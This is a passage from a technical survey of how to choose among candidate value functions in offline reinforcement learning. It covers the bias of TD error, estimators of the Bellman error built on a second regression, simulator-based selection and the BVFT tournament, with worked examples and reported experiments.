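If we search over all functions instead of these three, the lowest mean squared TD error is about 5.59, reached with values of 4.5 at s0, 7.76 at A and 2.24 at B. In the log, the reward is always 10 on leaving A and always 0 on leaving B, yet minimizing the squared TD error moves the two values toward each other. The estimate at s0 is correct only because A and B are equally likely, so their errors cancel.

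### Two next states from the same state and action

Jiang and Xie credit Baird (1995) with identifying the problem and proposing a remedy, now known as double sampling. From the same state and action, draw two next states independently, compute a TD error with each, and multiply the two errors together instead of squaring one of them. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

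E[δ₁δ₂ | s, a] = ε(s, a) × ε(s, a) = ε(s, a)².

For Q1 at s0, the product of the two TD errors is 20.25 when the draws match and −20.25 when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is zero, the correct squared Bellman error. For Q3, the possible TD errors are −4.3 and 4.7. The four equally likely products are 18.49, 22.09, −20.21 and −20.21, and they average 0.04, the square of Q3's Bellman error of 0.2.

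This is easy in a simulator, which one can reset to the same state repeatedly. A hospital can't return a patient to yesterday's condition and repeat the treatment to record a second outcome. A log contains usable pairs only if exactly the same state and action occur more than once. In the running example, every episode starts in s0, so one could pair up the episodes, but a log of patients contains hardly any such repeats.

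The bias disappears if s and a fully determine the next state and the evaluator averages f(s′, a′) over the target policy's actions, as the notation f(s′, π) implies, because the next value then has no variance. Sampling a single next action from a random policy would bring variance back even in a deterministic process. With random transitions, the size of the bias depends on how noisy the process is, as Zitovsky and colleagues note. Squared TD errors still rank the candidates by Bellman error if their variance terms are nearly equal or their Bellman errors are far enough apart. But the evaluator can't easily tell from the squared TD errors whether either condition holds, because each score is the sum of the two terms.

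For some years it was unclear whether anything could replace the second sample. Xie and Jiang's earlier *Batch Value-Function Approximation with Only Realizability* reports that almost nothing had been known about how to tell the optimal Q-function from a wrong one using a moderately sized log, apart from a conjecture that it was hard. Squared TD error was the only natural estimator of the Bellman error, but its bias made it unsuitable.

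### When no amount of data determines the Bellman error

Sutton and Barto argue in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the Bellman error is not learnable, meaning that two processes can produce identical data and still give the same function different Bellman errors. Their argument concerns a learner that observes only some features of each state, so different states can look the same.

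Their example has no actions. One process has two states, X and Y. X always leads to Y, with reward 0. From Y, the process returns to X half the time, with reward 1, and otherwise stays in Y, with reward −1.

The other process has two versions of Y, Y₁ and Y₂, that look identical to the learner. X leads to each with probability 1/2, again with reward 0. Y₁ always returns to X with reward 1. Y₂ always gives a reward of −1 and leads to Y₁ or Y₂ with probability 1/2 each.

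In both processes, the learner sees an X followed by a run of Ys. The reward is −1 after every Y except the last, when it is 1. A run of k Ys has probability 2^−k in both, so the data have the same distribution.

Now take γ = 0.9 and compare two candidates. One is zero everywhere, and the other is −0.5 at X and zero at Y.

| | Mean squared Bellman error in the process with one Y | In the process with two versions of Y |
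|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 at X, 0 at Y | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The zero function has the lower Bellman error in one process and the higher in the other. A selector that uses only X and Y can't distinguish the two processes, so it can't reliably return the candidate with the lower Bellman error. Longer trajectories don't help, because whole sequences also have the same distribution in both processes.

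This does not settle the matter for the selection problem as Liu, Zhao and colleagues pose it, because their log records the state itself, so Y₁ and Y₂ have separate entries. Wherever there are data, the distribution of the transitions (s, a, r, s′) determines the expected reward and next value, and therefore the Bellman error. With few states, one could estimate these expectations by averaging over repeated visits. In a large state space, states hardly ever recur in a finite log, so one has to assume something about how the expected next value varies from one state to another. Jiang and Xie make this weaker claim, that the Bellman error cannot be estimated "without further assumptions". Fitting a second regression is one way to use such an assumption.

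The stronger conclusion does apply when a log leaves out something that affects what happens next. Two patients with identical records may differ in some unmeasured way. If that difference affects how they respond to treatment, the records are features in Sutton and Barto's sense, and more records of the same kind won't reveal the Bellman error of the underlying process.

### Early experiments with TD errors

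Three studies from 2019 to 2021 used TD errors to choose among trained agents and got poor results. According to Zitovsky and colleagues, such results led many researchers to believe that Bellman errors were useless for model selection. The bias may be one reason for the poor results, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The studies also measured how well each score ranked policies, not how well it chose among value functions for one fixed target policy.

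Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, used tasks that end in either success or failure. They computed the mean squared TD error of many Q-functions on held-out data and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare it with the success rate of each function's greedy policy. The correlation is −1 when one ordering is the reverse of the other, so it would be near −1 if lower TD error reliably indicated a higher success rate.

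| Task | Correlation of squared TD error with success |
|---|---|
| Binary tree, deterministic | −0.15 |
| Binary tree, 40% of actions replaced at random | −0.07 |
| Pong | −0.18 |
| Pong, previous action repeated 25% of the time | −0.15 |
| Simulated robot grasping, training objects | −0.37 |
| Simulated robot grasping, new objects | −0.51 |
| Real robot grasping | +0.48 |

The tree is the most informative case. It has six levels and one successful leaf. The log holds 1,000 episodes of random moves, and the candidates are 1,000 functions whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1. The squared TD error has no bias here because the transitions are deterministic, and missing data is unlikely to be a problem with so many episodes in such a small tree. The correlation was still only −0.15. Nearly all random functions violate the Bellman equation badly, and the size of the violation has little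 to do with which action they rank first. In Pong, making the game more random barely changed the result.

Irpan and colleagues attribute the problem to the criterion's goal. A function can have a large TD error and still lead to an optimal policy, like the optimal Q-function multiplied by 100 in the earlier example. This objection applies to choosing policies, not to evaluating them.

On the real robot, the correlation had the wrong sign, so models with higher TD errors tended to grasp better. With only 15 models, though, a correlation of 0.48 could be chance. Many of the models were trained only in simulation and then tested on real camera images, which is another possible source of error. The held-out data did contain useful information, since a score that compared the Q-values in successful episodes with those in all episodes had a correlation of 0.94 with real grasping success.

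Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried average TD error on the 2,560 policies mentioned earlier, 256 per task. They computed it with two value functions for each policy, one from training and one fitted with FQE, and report that it performed "quite poorly overall" at ranking the policies with either. By contrast, FQE's estimates of the policies' returns had rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that kept policies close to the logged behaviour.

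The bias from squaring may not have contributed to this failure. The formula in their appendix averages the TD error without squaring it, so no variance term appears, although positive and negative errors can cancel. Their explanation is that the TD error reflects the quality of the value function more than the quality of the policy. A perfect value function for a terrible policy has zero Bellman error, so even measuring the Bellman error exactly would not show which of the 256 policies was best.

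The bias is a more plausible explanation in the third study, because its transitions are random. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) used a simulator of sepsis patients in which treatments change vital signs with set probabilities. The reward is 1 if the patient survives, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step. They trained 96 Q-networks with different sizes, learning rates and numbers of training rounds on 10,000 episodes of random treatment, then scored them on another 10,000. They repeated the experiment ten times. TD error had a rank correlation below 0.3 with the policies' true values, compared with 0.89 for FQE and 0.74 for a form of importance sampling.

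The choice of candidates could also have made TD error a worse guide here. Sixteen of the 96 networks had only one round of training, which starts from the zero function and so teaches a network to predict just the immediate reward. Apart from fitting errors, such a network outputs zero until the episode is about to end. Its TD error is zero on every transition except the one into the final state, although the network has learned nothing about how to reach that state. A better-trained network has values that vary throughout the episode, and each random change in a patient's vital signs can add to its squared TD error. The barely trained network therefore benefits both from the variance term and from rewards so sparse that its true Bellman error is zero at most steps. Removing the bias would remove only the first advantage.

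## Estimating the Bellman error with a second regression

For a fixed candidate f, the image (T^π f)(s, a) is the average of r + γf(s′, π) over the rewards r and next states s′ that could follow s and a. Ordinary regression estimates this average. The evaluator computes the label y = r + γf(s′, π) for every logged transition, fits a function h that predicts y from s and a, and uses h in place of the unknown image. This is one round of FQE starting from f. If f is the true Q-function, the round should return f unchanged, apart from fitting error.

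The running example has only three states, so h can be the average label in each state. Suppose that 60 of 100 logged episodes happened to go through A. For Q1, the average label at s0 is 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4. Its estimated Bellman error is therefore 4.5 − 5.4 = −0.9 at s0 and zero at A and B, and the squared error averaged over the log is 0.4. The same calculation gives 3.0 for Q2 and 2.2 for Q3. The correct candidate, Q1, therefore has the lowest estimate, whereas the squared TD error is lowest for Q2 on this log, as on every other.

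When states hardly ever recur, h has to generalise from one state to another, and the evaluator must decide what kind of function to fit. Held-out transitions can settle this, because the labels do not change once the candidate is fixed. The average held-out loss of any h is

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h − T^π f)²] + E[Var(y | s, a)].

The first term on the right is the regression's excess risk. The last term is the same for every h, so a lower loss means a better estimate of the image.

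### From the fitted image to a score

An estimator from 2008 keeps the squared TD error and subtracts the noise. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos introduced it in a paper on learning policies by minimising Bellman errors. In the form that Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give, a candidate's score is

L(f) − min L(h), with L(h) = the average over the log of (h(s, a) − y)²,

where the minimum runs over a chosen class of functions h. The first term is the candidate's mean squared TD error, which contains both its Bellman error and the noise in its labels. If the class contains the image, the second term is the noise alone. In the long run, Q1 scores 10.125 − 10.125 = 0 and Q2 scores 6.145 − 3.645 = 2.5, which are their true mean squared Bellman errors.

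Supervised Bellman Validation (Zitovsky et al., 2023) compares the candidate directly with its fitted image. The evaluator randomly assigns 80% of the trajectories to a training set and the rest to a validation set, then trains the candidates on the training set. For each candidate, the evaluator fits several regressions to the labels on the training set and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. The score is the average of (f − h)² over the validation set, and the evaluator selects the candidate with the lowest score. Zitovsky and colleagues designed the method for estimates of the optimal Q-function, so their labels contain a maximum over next actions. For a fixed target policy, the labels use f(s′, π) instead.

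This scheme uses the same transitions to train a candidate and to estimate its image, which could bias the estimate. On two Atari games, Zitovsky and colleagues instead fitted the images of ten Q-functions on separate data half the size. The validation loss was consistently higher, so on these datasets halving the data did more harm than reusing it.

### Predicting the TD error itself

Identifiable Bellman Error Selection, the method that Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proposed in 2026, starts from the 2008 estimator and changes what the regression predicts. Write the TD error as δ = f − y. For any prediction h of the label, let g = f − h, which is the corresponding prediction of the TD error. Then h − y = δ − g, and each transition contributes

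(f − y)² − (h − y)² = δ² − (δ − g)² = 2gδ − g²

to the score. To see what this measures, fix s and a and average over what happens next. The average of δ is the Bellman error ε, so the contribution becomes

2gε − g² = ε² − (g − ε)².

This is largest when g = ε, where it equals ε². The score is therefore the part of the squared TD error that one can predict from the state and action. For the true Q-function, TD errors are unpredictable noise around zero, so the score should be zero.

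The algorithm takes several function classes, such as neural networks of different sizes. For each candidate, it fits one function g from each class to the TD errors δ in the training data and keeps the g with the lowest squared loss on validation data. It then averages 2gδ − g² over the training data and returns the candidate with the lowest average. The number of regressions is proportional to the number of candidates.

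Algebraically, this is the 2008 estimator with a different class of functions h. The labels are just as noisy, because subtracting f(s, a) does not change the variation between transitions from the same state and action. But the function to be learned may be much simpler. The image of a good candidate is about as complicated as the candidate itself, while its Bellman error is close to zero everywhere, and almost any class contains a function close to zero. Suppose a candidate's values are around 500 and its Bellman errors around 1. A regression that predicts the image to within 1% can be off by 5, which is several times the Bellman error. A regression on the TD errors can start at zero and only has to learn a function with values around 1. In their experiments, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues needed less data with this target than with the image.

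The advantage is smaller for bad candidates, whose Bellman errors may be complicated functions. If g misses part of the error, the score is too low and the candidate looks better than it is. Scoring on the training data raises the score by a smaller amount, because g also fits some of the noise. In a linear regression with d weights and n transitions, pure noise with variance σ² adds about σ²d/n to the score. The score therefore still slightly favors candidates with low-variance labels, but this bias shrinks as the log grows.

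### What the regression must be able to represent

All these scores depend on the regression class containing the image of every candidate, or a close approximation to it. For the version that predicts TD errors, the class must contain the candidates' Bellman errors instead. This requirement is a form of Bellman completeness, which theorists usually assume for FQE, where the function class must contain the images of all its own members.

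The assumption here is milder in two ways. It concerns only m Bellman images, one for each candidate. And because the regression class is separate from the candidates, enlarging it requires more data but can't break the assumption, whereas enlarging the function class in FQE can.

Suppose the assumption fails because the evaluator's regression cannot distinguish A from B in the running example and must give both the same value. Its best estimate of the image at A and B is then 5, the average of 10 and 0. With unlimited data, the scores are as follows.

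| | True mean squared Bellman error | Squared TD error minus regression loss | Distance from the fitted image | Predictable part of the TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 0 | −12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Q2 | 2.5 | −10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Q3 | 2.02 | −10.48 | 14.52 | 2.02 |

Comparing candidates with the fitted image now selects Q2, because the missing detail at A and B raises Q1's estimated error. The 2008 estimator still selects Q1, but only because the regression's excess risk happens to be 12.5 for all three candidates. When the excess risk varies, subtracting it favours the candidates whose images the class fits worst. Predicting the TD error also selects Q1, because the class can represent its Bellman error of zero exactly. However, this method estimates Q2's Bellman error as 0.5 instead of 2.5, because the errors of −3 at A and 1 at B partly cancel.

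Zitovsky and colleagues suggest a check that would catch this fault. A well-fitted h should predict the labels at least as well as the candidate does, so its validation loss should not exceed the candidate's squared TD error. Here the regression loss for Q1 is 22.6 and the squared TD error is 10.1, so the regression needs improving. The regressions for Q2 and Q3 also fail the check.

It does not detect the error in a candidate that misses the same distinction as the regression. Running FQE with the restricted class would produce the values 4.5 at s0 and 5 at both A and B. Another round of FQE leaves this function unchanged, so its distance from the fitted image is zero, as are the other two scores, although its true mean squared Bellman error is 12.5. This is why Zitovsky and colleagues warn against judging a candidate by running its own algorithm for another round. Their method chooses the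 regression class separately, by validation loss, and any available class that could distinguish A from B would have been chosen by a wide margin.

### Adding a bound on the regression's error

An older method, BErMin, tries to account for a bad regression within the score. Farahmand and Szepesvári published it in *Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). As Zitovsky and colleagues describe it, the data fall into three independent parts: one for training the candidates, one for fitting their images and one for scoring. A candidate's score is

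(average of (f − h)²)/(1 − a)² + b,

where b is an upper bound on the excess risk of h that holds with high probability, and a is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of the two terms. A candidate can no longer win just because a poor regression happened to land near it, provided that b reflects how poor the regression is.

In return, the method has a guarantee for finite samples. With high probability, the mean squared Bellman error of the selected candidate is at most

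4(1 + a)/(1 − a)² · min(2 × the candidate's mean squared Bellman error + 3b),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n, where the minimum runs over the candidates. The multiple of the best candidate's error is 48 at a = ½ and approaches 8 as a approaches zero. This is an oracle inequality for the Bellman error. It does not directly bound the value error.

Finding b is difficult because validation loss measures excess risk plus noise, and the evaluator doesn't know how much of the loss is noise. Theoretical bounds exist for some regressions, but Zitovsky and colleagues argue that those for neural networks rest on assumptions that don't hold for data like Atari's and would probably be too loose anyway. They report that the original paper included no experiments, and they knew of no successful use on large problems since. A bound also wouldn't correct every wrong ranking. In the example above, b would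 have to be at least 12.5 for each candidate. With b at exactly 12.5, Q2 would still rank first, though the large scores would show that the comparison was unreliable.

### Testing nested function classes

One can avoid estimating the Bellman error when choosing between function classes for the same algorithm. The ModBE method requires nested classes, such as linear functions of 10, 20 and 40 features where each feature set includes the previous one. Lee and colleagues designed it for fitted Q-iteration, the counterpart of FQE for learning policies, in problems with a fixed number of steps.

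The method first trains the smallest class on 80% of the data, producing one value function for each step. It then fits each larger class to the labels from that run. Both sets of functions predict the same labels, so their losses on the remaining 20% of the data contain the same noise, and the difference between those losses reflects only how well the functions fit. If a larger class does better by more than a set tolerance at any step, the current class is evidently not complete, and the method repeats the process with the next class. It stops when no larger class improves on the current one by more than the tolerance.

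Lee and colleagues prove that the loss from using the resulting policy instead of the optimal one is of order √(log|F|/n), where |F| is the number of functions in the smallest complete class. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this matches what an evaluator who knew that class in advance could achieve. This rate requires a tolerance of order log|F|/n. A cruder test that bounded the error of each loss separately would give only a fourth root instead of a square root. If no class is complete, the guarantee gains a term for how badly each class fits the images of functions in the largest class.

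The same test would work for choosing the function class in FQE, with the average over the target policy's actions replacing the maximum. But it cannot choose between finished Q-functions from different sources or between learning rates, because neither gives a nested sequence of classes. The test only fits the larger class to the smaller one's labels, and does not compute the Q-function that the larger class would have produced.

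### Candidates that come from simulators

Sometimes each candidate is the Q-function of the target policy in some simulator. For example, an engineer who knows the general physics of a machine but not its friction may build one simulator for each plausible friction value. Liu, Zhao and colleagues show that the simulators can then supply the regression class.

The usual score for a simulator, the distance between simulated and logged next states, is biased when transitions are random. Suppose the process in the running example went from s0 to A 70% of the time, and the distance is 1 whenever the simulated and logged states differ. A perfect simulator's next state would differ from the logged one 42% of the time, while a simulator that always went to A would differ only 30% of the time and get a better score. Scoring by the probability that a simulator assigns to each logged next state would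 avoid the bias, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that most complex simulators can produce samples but not probabilities.

They instead estimate the Bellman error of each simulator's Q-function. Let Qᵢ be the target policy's Q-function in simulator i. Each of the m simulators has its own Bellman operator Tⱼ, giving a possible image TⱼQᵢ. They compute this image at a logged state and action by resetting simulator j to that point, drawing many next states and averaging Qᵢ over them. If one simulator has the true transitions, one of these m functions is the true image. The regression class for Qᵢ therefore needs only these m functions, and there is no network to train.

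Suppose again that A and B are equally likely, and that two simulators both have the correct rewards. The first also has the correct probabilities, while the second goes to A 80% of the time. Their Q-functions agree at A and B but give 4.5 and 7.2 at s0. For the second simulator, the labels at s0 are 9 or 0 with equal probability. Its own value of 7.2 has an average squared loss of 27.54 on these labels, while the first simulator's image, 4.5, has a loss of 20.25. Since s0 makes up half the data, the 2008 estimator gives the second simulator a score of ½ × (27.54 − 20.25) = 3.645, which is its true mean squared Bellman error. For the first simulator, no other image has a lower loss than its own value, so its score is zero.

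Each candidate Qᵢ satisfies the Bellman equation of its own simulator, so TᵢQᵢ = Qᵢ and Qᵢ is always in its own regression class. Its score therefore can't be negative, and it is positive only if another simulator predicts the candidate's labels better than Qᵢ does.

A finite class also gives a good rate. If the true process is among the simulators, the standard analysis of least squares bounds the selected candidate's mean squared Bellman error, with high probability, by a constant times V² log(m)/n, where V is the largest possible return. Putting this into the coverage bound from earlier gives an error in the estimated return of order

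√C · V/(1 − γ) · √(log(m)/n).

Halving the error takes four times as many transitions, and the number of transitions needed depends on the number of simulators only through its logarithm. The method is computationally demanding, because m simulators require m² images. The assumption is also stronger than realizability, because a simulator with the wrong transitions can still have the right Q-function for one policy, but its images of the other candidates may be wrong.

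### Does this only move the tuning problem?

Without simulators, the evaluator has to choose a regression class, which arguably brings back the original difficulty. Lee and colleagues call this choice "another unsolved model selection problem", because a small class may not include the candidate's Bellman image and a large one may need more data than the log contains.

Choosing a model for the second regression is still easier than choosing one for FQE. The regression's labels are fixed, so with enough validation data, the held-out loss ranks the models correctly. An evaluator can try linear models, decision trees and networks on each candidate and keep whichever predicts best. Held-out loss can't show whether FQE's final answer is right, because FQE changes its labels in every round.

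Validation can't show whether the best regression is good enough. In the running example, Q2 and Q3 have Bellman errors of 2.5 and 2.02, so the regressions must be accurate to well within 0.48 to rank them. The loss for Q2 cannot fall below 3.645, but the evaluator does not know this figure, so a loss of 4.2 might mean a nearly perfect regression on noisy labels or a poor one on cleaner labels. Trying more classes can lower the loss, but the evaluator still won't know how close it is to the minimum.

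Zitovsky and colleagues show how much the difference in tuning can matter. They used FQE to rank policies in two simulated problems, with two settings of FQE's training algorithm in each, and measured the average value of the top three policies on a scale from 0 to 1. In a bicycle-balancing task, two settings of the decision trees gave averages of 0.239 and 0.878. In a mobile health trial, the average was 0 with a heavy penalty on large weights and 0.984 without it. An evaluator could not have determined from the log which setting to use. In three of the four cases, the policy ranked first was the candidate trained with the same settings as FQE.

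### Supervised Bellman Validation in practice

Of the methods compared on the same two problems, only Supervised Bellman Validation, which uses the second regression, did well on both. Zitovsky and colleagues generated ten datasets for each problem and tuned a separate regression for every candidate. The bicycle task has little randomness, and its rewards usually arrive only after nearly 100 steps. On this task, Supervised Bellman Validation and squared TD error did about equally well, with top-three values of 82% and 83% of the possible range, compared with 72% for a learned transition model. Importance sampling gave almost every policy an estimate of zero. The health trial is noisy, with frequent rewards and only 30 short episodes per dataset. There, importance sampling did much better and squared TD error much worse.

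This fits the theory, as does a smaller experiment that varied the randomness of one process. The performance of squared TD error fell quickly as the noise increased, while that of Supervised Bellman Validation stayed stable.

The largest test used four Atari games, with three datasets per game and 10 million training transitions in each. The candidates were Q-networks from a shallow and a deep configuration (only the shallow one for Pong), saved at 50 points in training. Each method picked five candidates. In the table, 0% means it chose the five worst policies and 100% means it chose the five best. Brackets show the range over the three datasets. FQE ran on only one dataset per game because it takes so much compute.

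| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% (93–98) | 81% (73–90) | 69% (62–74) | 65% (60–71) |
| Squared TD error | 87% (77–98) | 64% (43–77) | 60% (51–67) | 47% (44–52) |
| Importance sampling | 66% (45–90) | 37% (34–39) | 43% (37–55) | 24% (13–34) |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

On the datasets that FQE also used, Supervised Bellman Validation scored 98%, 69%, 73% and 70%. The figure for Breakout lies outside the range in the table, so one of the two must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The lead over FQE is large on three games, but the comparison was uneven because Zitovsky and colleagues tuned their regression network extensively by validation loss, while FQE used a standard, much smaller network. FQE usually ranked the shallow candidates above the deep ones, although the best policies on those three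 games were deep. A better network might have corrected this, but they would answer that an evaluator cannot find that network from the log. The set of candidates may also have helped their method, since the deep configuration used a network design that had already done well at predicting images.

That design was useful for more than selection. On one Seaquest dataset, they trained Q-networks with four architectures and used each architecture to predict the image of a fixed Q-function under the Bellman operator.

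| Architecture | Validation loss when predicting the image | Game score as a Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Original Atari network | 0.097 | 7,169 |
| IMPALA, a deeper network from earlier work | 0.089 | 8,691 |
| Moderately deep | 0.079 | 18,337 |
| Deep | 0.065 | 22,573 |

The order is the same in both columns. Four networks on one game are not much evidence, but the relationship makes sense because a Q-network has to fit images of this kind throughout its training.

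Computation is the main obstacle. The method took less than ten minutes on the smaller problems, but a single Atari dataset took about a week on six high-end GPUs, and FQE took about two weeks. To save time, Zitovsky and colleagues usually started each regression network from the one for the previous candidate, and stopped once the top five had not changed for five candidates in a row. Squared TD error takes almost no time to compute. It has no bias in deterministic processes, so they expect it to do better there than a method that adds the error of a second regression.

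All these experiments judged Q-functions by the policies they produce, which is a harder test for a Bellman criterion than judging them by their values. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest using Supervised Bellman Validation to tune FQE for each policy, then ranking the policies with FQE, which would suit a Bellman criterion better. They did not try this, because every setting of FQE for every policy would need its own second regression.

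## Comparing candidates in pairs by grouping similar states

The evaluator has to supply a function class for the second regression. Xie and Jiang asked whether the evaluator could do without one. Given only two candidate functions, one of them correct, can the evaluator tell which is correct from a moderate amount of logged exploratory data? A moderate amount here is one that doesn't grow with the number of states, or exponentially with the horizon.

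Xie and Jiang showed that this is possible if the data meet a strong condition, although it had earlier been conjectured to be hard. Their method, the Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), builds the function class from the two candidates being compared. They studied the optimal Q-function, but the same construction works for Q^π if the maximum over next actions is replaced with an average under the target policy.

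### Groups made from the candidates' own values

Given two candidates, f and g, we put two state-action pairs in the same group if f gives them equal values and g does too. The states in a group may look nothing alike. We then compute the usual label r + γf(s′, π) for each logged transition and average the labels within each group, which gives a new function, T_{f,g} f, with one value per group. This is the regression from the previous section, with functions that are constant on each group as the regression class. The distance between f and T_{f,g} f measures how badly f violates this grouped version of the Bellman equation.

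If f is the true Q-function, the distance goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The average label at each state-action pair is then (T^π Q^π)(s, a) = Q^π(s, a). All pairs in a group have the same true value, so the average label over the group is also that value. This holds even if the pairs lead to different futures. For example, a state with a guaranteed reward of 4.5 could share a group with the running example's s0, which leads to either 10 or nothing.

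If g is correct and every state-action pair appears in the data, a wrong f can't also have a distance of zero. Averaging within groups is the same as applying the Bellman operator of a slightly different process. From any state-action pair, this process jumps to a random pair in the same group, chosen in proportion to how often it appears in the data, and then takes that pair's reward and next state. Like any Bellman operator, this one shrinks gaps between functions, so it leaves only Q^π unchanged. Regression onto other classes can widen gaps, which is how FQE can diverge.

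Researchers had known since the 1990s that piecewise constant functions are stable in this way, but it was hard to find groups of states on which an unknown function is constant. Xie and Jiang's solution relies on the function being one of the two candidates, without knowing which one.

### From two candidates to a tournament

With m candidates, one could group state-action pairs by all the candidates' values at once, but there would be far too many groups. If each of 15 candidates takes 10 different values, there could be 10¹⁵ groups, compared with at most 100 for two candidates. BVFT therefore compares the candidates in pairs and gives each one its worst result:

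loss(Qᵢ) = max over j of √( average over the log of (Qᵢ(s, a) − (Tᵢⱼ Qᵢ)(s, a))² ),

where Tᵢⱼ averages within the groups made from Qᵢ and Qⱼ. The selector returns the candidate with the lowest loss.

Most pairs don't include the correct function, and their results mean little but do no harm. Every comparison used to compute the correct candidate's loss includes the correct function, so that loss is zero in the long run. Every wrong candidate is compared with the correct one once, and that comparison alone makes its loss positive.

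The running example shows why the worst case matters. The restricted regression in the previous section gave zero loss to a candidate, Q4, with values of 4.5 at s0 and 5 at both A and B. If BVFT groups states by Q4's values alone, A and B share a group, their average label is 5, and the loss is again zero. But the correct candidate, Q1, has values of 10 at A and 0 at B, so comparing Q4 with Q1 separates the two states and raises the loss to √12.5, or about 3.5.

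Xie and Jiang took the idea of a tournament partly from statistics. The Scheffé tournament chooses among candidate probability distributions using a distance between distributions. When there are very many possible outcomes, this distance is impossible to estimate for a single candidate. Comparing candidates in pairs avoids this problem, both for that distance and for the Bellman error.

BVFT needs little computation because it doesn't train any models. It needs each candidate's value at every logged state and action, and the candidate's average value under π at every next state. Computing the averages within groups then takes a number of steps proportional to m²n for m candidates and n transitions, which is about 11 million for 15 candidates and 50,000 transitions. The m² factor makes the computation much heavier with hundreds of candidates.

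### How wide to make the groups

A neural network rarely outputs the same number twice, so grouping by exact value would put almost every transition in its own group. Xie and Jiang therefore round each candidate's values to a grid, moving no value by more than a chosen width w. If V is the largest possible return, two candidates produce at most (V/w)² groups.

If w is too large, the correct function varies noticeably within a group, and its loss can be as high as 2w even with unlimited data. If w is too small, the groups hold too few transitions to average out the noise. With one transition per group, the average label is that transition's label, r + γf(s′, π), which differs from f(s, a) by the TD error. The loss is then the root mean squared TD error whichever candidate f is paired with, so BVFT has the same bias as the TD-error selector it was meant to replace.

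If a group holds k transitions with the same expected label and a label variance of σ², its average label has a variance of σ²/k. The squared loss is therefore the squared Bellman error plus σ²/k, whereas the squared TD error is the squared Bellman error plus σ². As k grows, the loss moves gradually from the squared TD error towards the squared Bellman error.

Suppose every state in the running example also includes an irrelevant random number, redrawn at each step, that slightly affects the candidates' outputs. Then no state occurs twice, but rounding the outputs still puts transitions from s0 into groups. With k transitions in each of these groups, the expected squared losses are as follows.

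| Transitions per group | Q1 (correct) | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (squared TD error) | 10.13 | 6.15 | 12.15 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 4.32 | 7.08 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.72 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 2.86 | 3.03 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.50 | 2.02 |

Groups of three are enough to rank Q1 ahead on average, although the estimates are far from the true Bellman errors. Candidates that are closer to each other require larger groups.

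### Why the guarantee needs so much data

For a fixed target policy, Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Xie and Jiang's proof to bound the selected candidate's value error. With probability at least 1 − δ, its root mean square is at most

εV + (2 + 4√C)/(1 − γ) · (the largest value error of the best candidate),

if the number of transitions is of order

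C² log(m/δ) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴).

C measures coverage, as defined below. The bound holds under any distribution over state-action pairs that gives no pair more than C times its probability in the data. One such distribution is that of starting states paired with the target policy's actions, so the estimated return is also accurate.

The number of transitions needed grows like 1/ε⁴ for two reasons. Rounding adds to the error, so w must shrink in proportion to ε, which makes the number of groups grow like 1/ε². Estimating the averages to within ε takes a further factor of 1/ε², as in ordinary statistics. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many transitions, compared with four times for the regression on simulators.

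The bound is far too large to use for planning a study. Suppose there are ten candidates, one of them correct, with two actions, γ = 0.9, and C = 2, the lowest value possible with two actions. With the constants in Zhang and Jiang's proof, the bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ transitions to guarantee an error of at most 10% of V with 95% confidence. The prescribed width gives each candidate about 1,100 levels, and so up to 1.3 million groups per pair. The bound doesn't grow with the number of states, but experiments are needed to show how well the method works at ordinary sample sizes.

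### The condition on the data

Xie and Jiang assume that every state-action pair has a positive probability under the data distribution μ, and that there are finite constants C_A and C_S such that, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

- μ(a|s) ≥ 1/C_A,
- P(s′|s, a) ≤ C_S · μ(s′), and
- d₀(s) ≤ C_S · μ(s).

P is the transition probability, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and C = C_A · C_S. In the running example, ignoring the end of the process, C_A = 1 and C_S = 2. For instance, the process moves from s0 to A with probability ½, which is twice A's ¼ share of the data.

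The usual density-ratio bound is weaker, requiring only that the states and actions a policy visits at each step be at most C times as likely as in the data. Xie and Jiang's condition implies that bound, because the distribution of states after any step is an average of transition probabilities, each of which is within the limit.

The reverse fails badly when transitions are deterministic. Each next state then has probability 1, so each must make up at least 1/C_S of the data. A deterministic process that can reach a million states therefore has a C_S of at least a million, even if the log comes from the target policy and the usual ratio is 1. The condition restricts the process as well as the log, and is easiest to meet when transitions spread probability over many next states. If every transition distribution is a mixture of the same d distributions, some data distribution achieves C ≤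 d times the number of actions, however many states there are.

The condition has to be this strong because of the jumps within groups. The proof tracks errors along the paths of the averaged process, which can jump to states that the target policy would rarely or never reach in the real process. A bound on every transition still holds after transitions are averaged, so it applies to the averaged process whatever the groups are. The usual bound doesn't carry over this way, and Xie and Jiang give an example in which BVFT fails under it.

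Their condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose there is only one action, the starting states follow the same distribution as the data, and a step of the process leaves that distribution unchanged. The averaged process also leaves it unchanged, however the states are grouped, so the relevant ratio is 1 even when C_S is very large.

As a practical remedy, Xie and Jiang also suggest trying different grids and preferring one whose smallest group holds as many transitions as possible. If every group holds at least a share p of the data, 1/p can replace C in the argument, apart from small errors, with no other condition on coverage. Such a grid may not exist for every pair, but with few candidates it is feasible to look for one.

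### Removing the width as a setting

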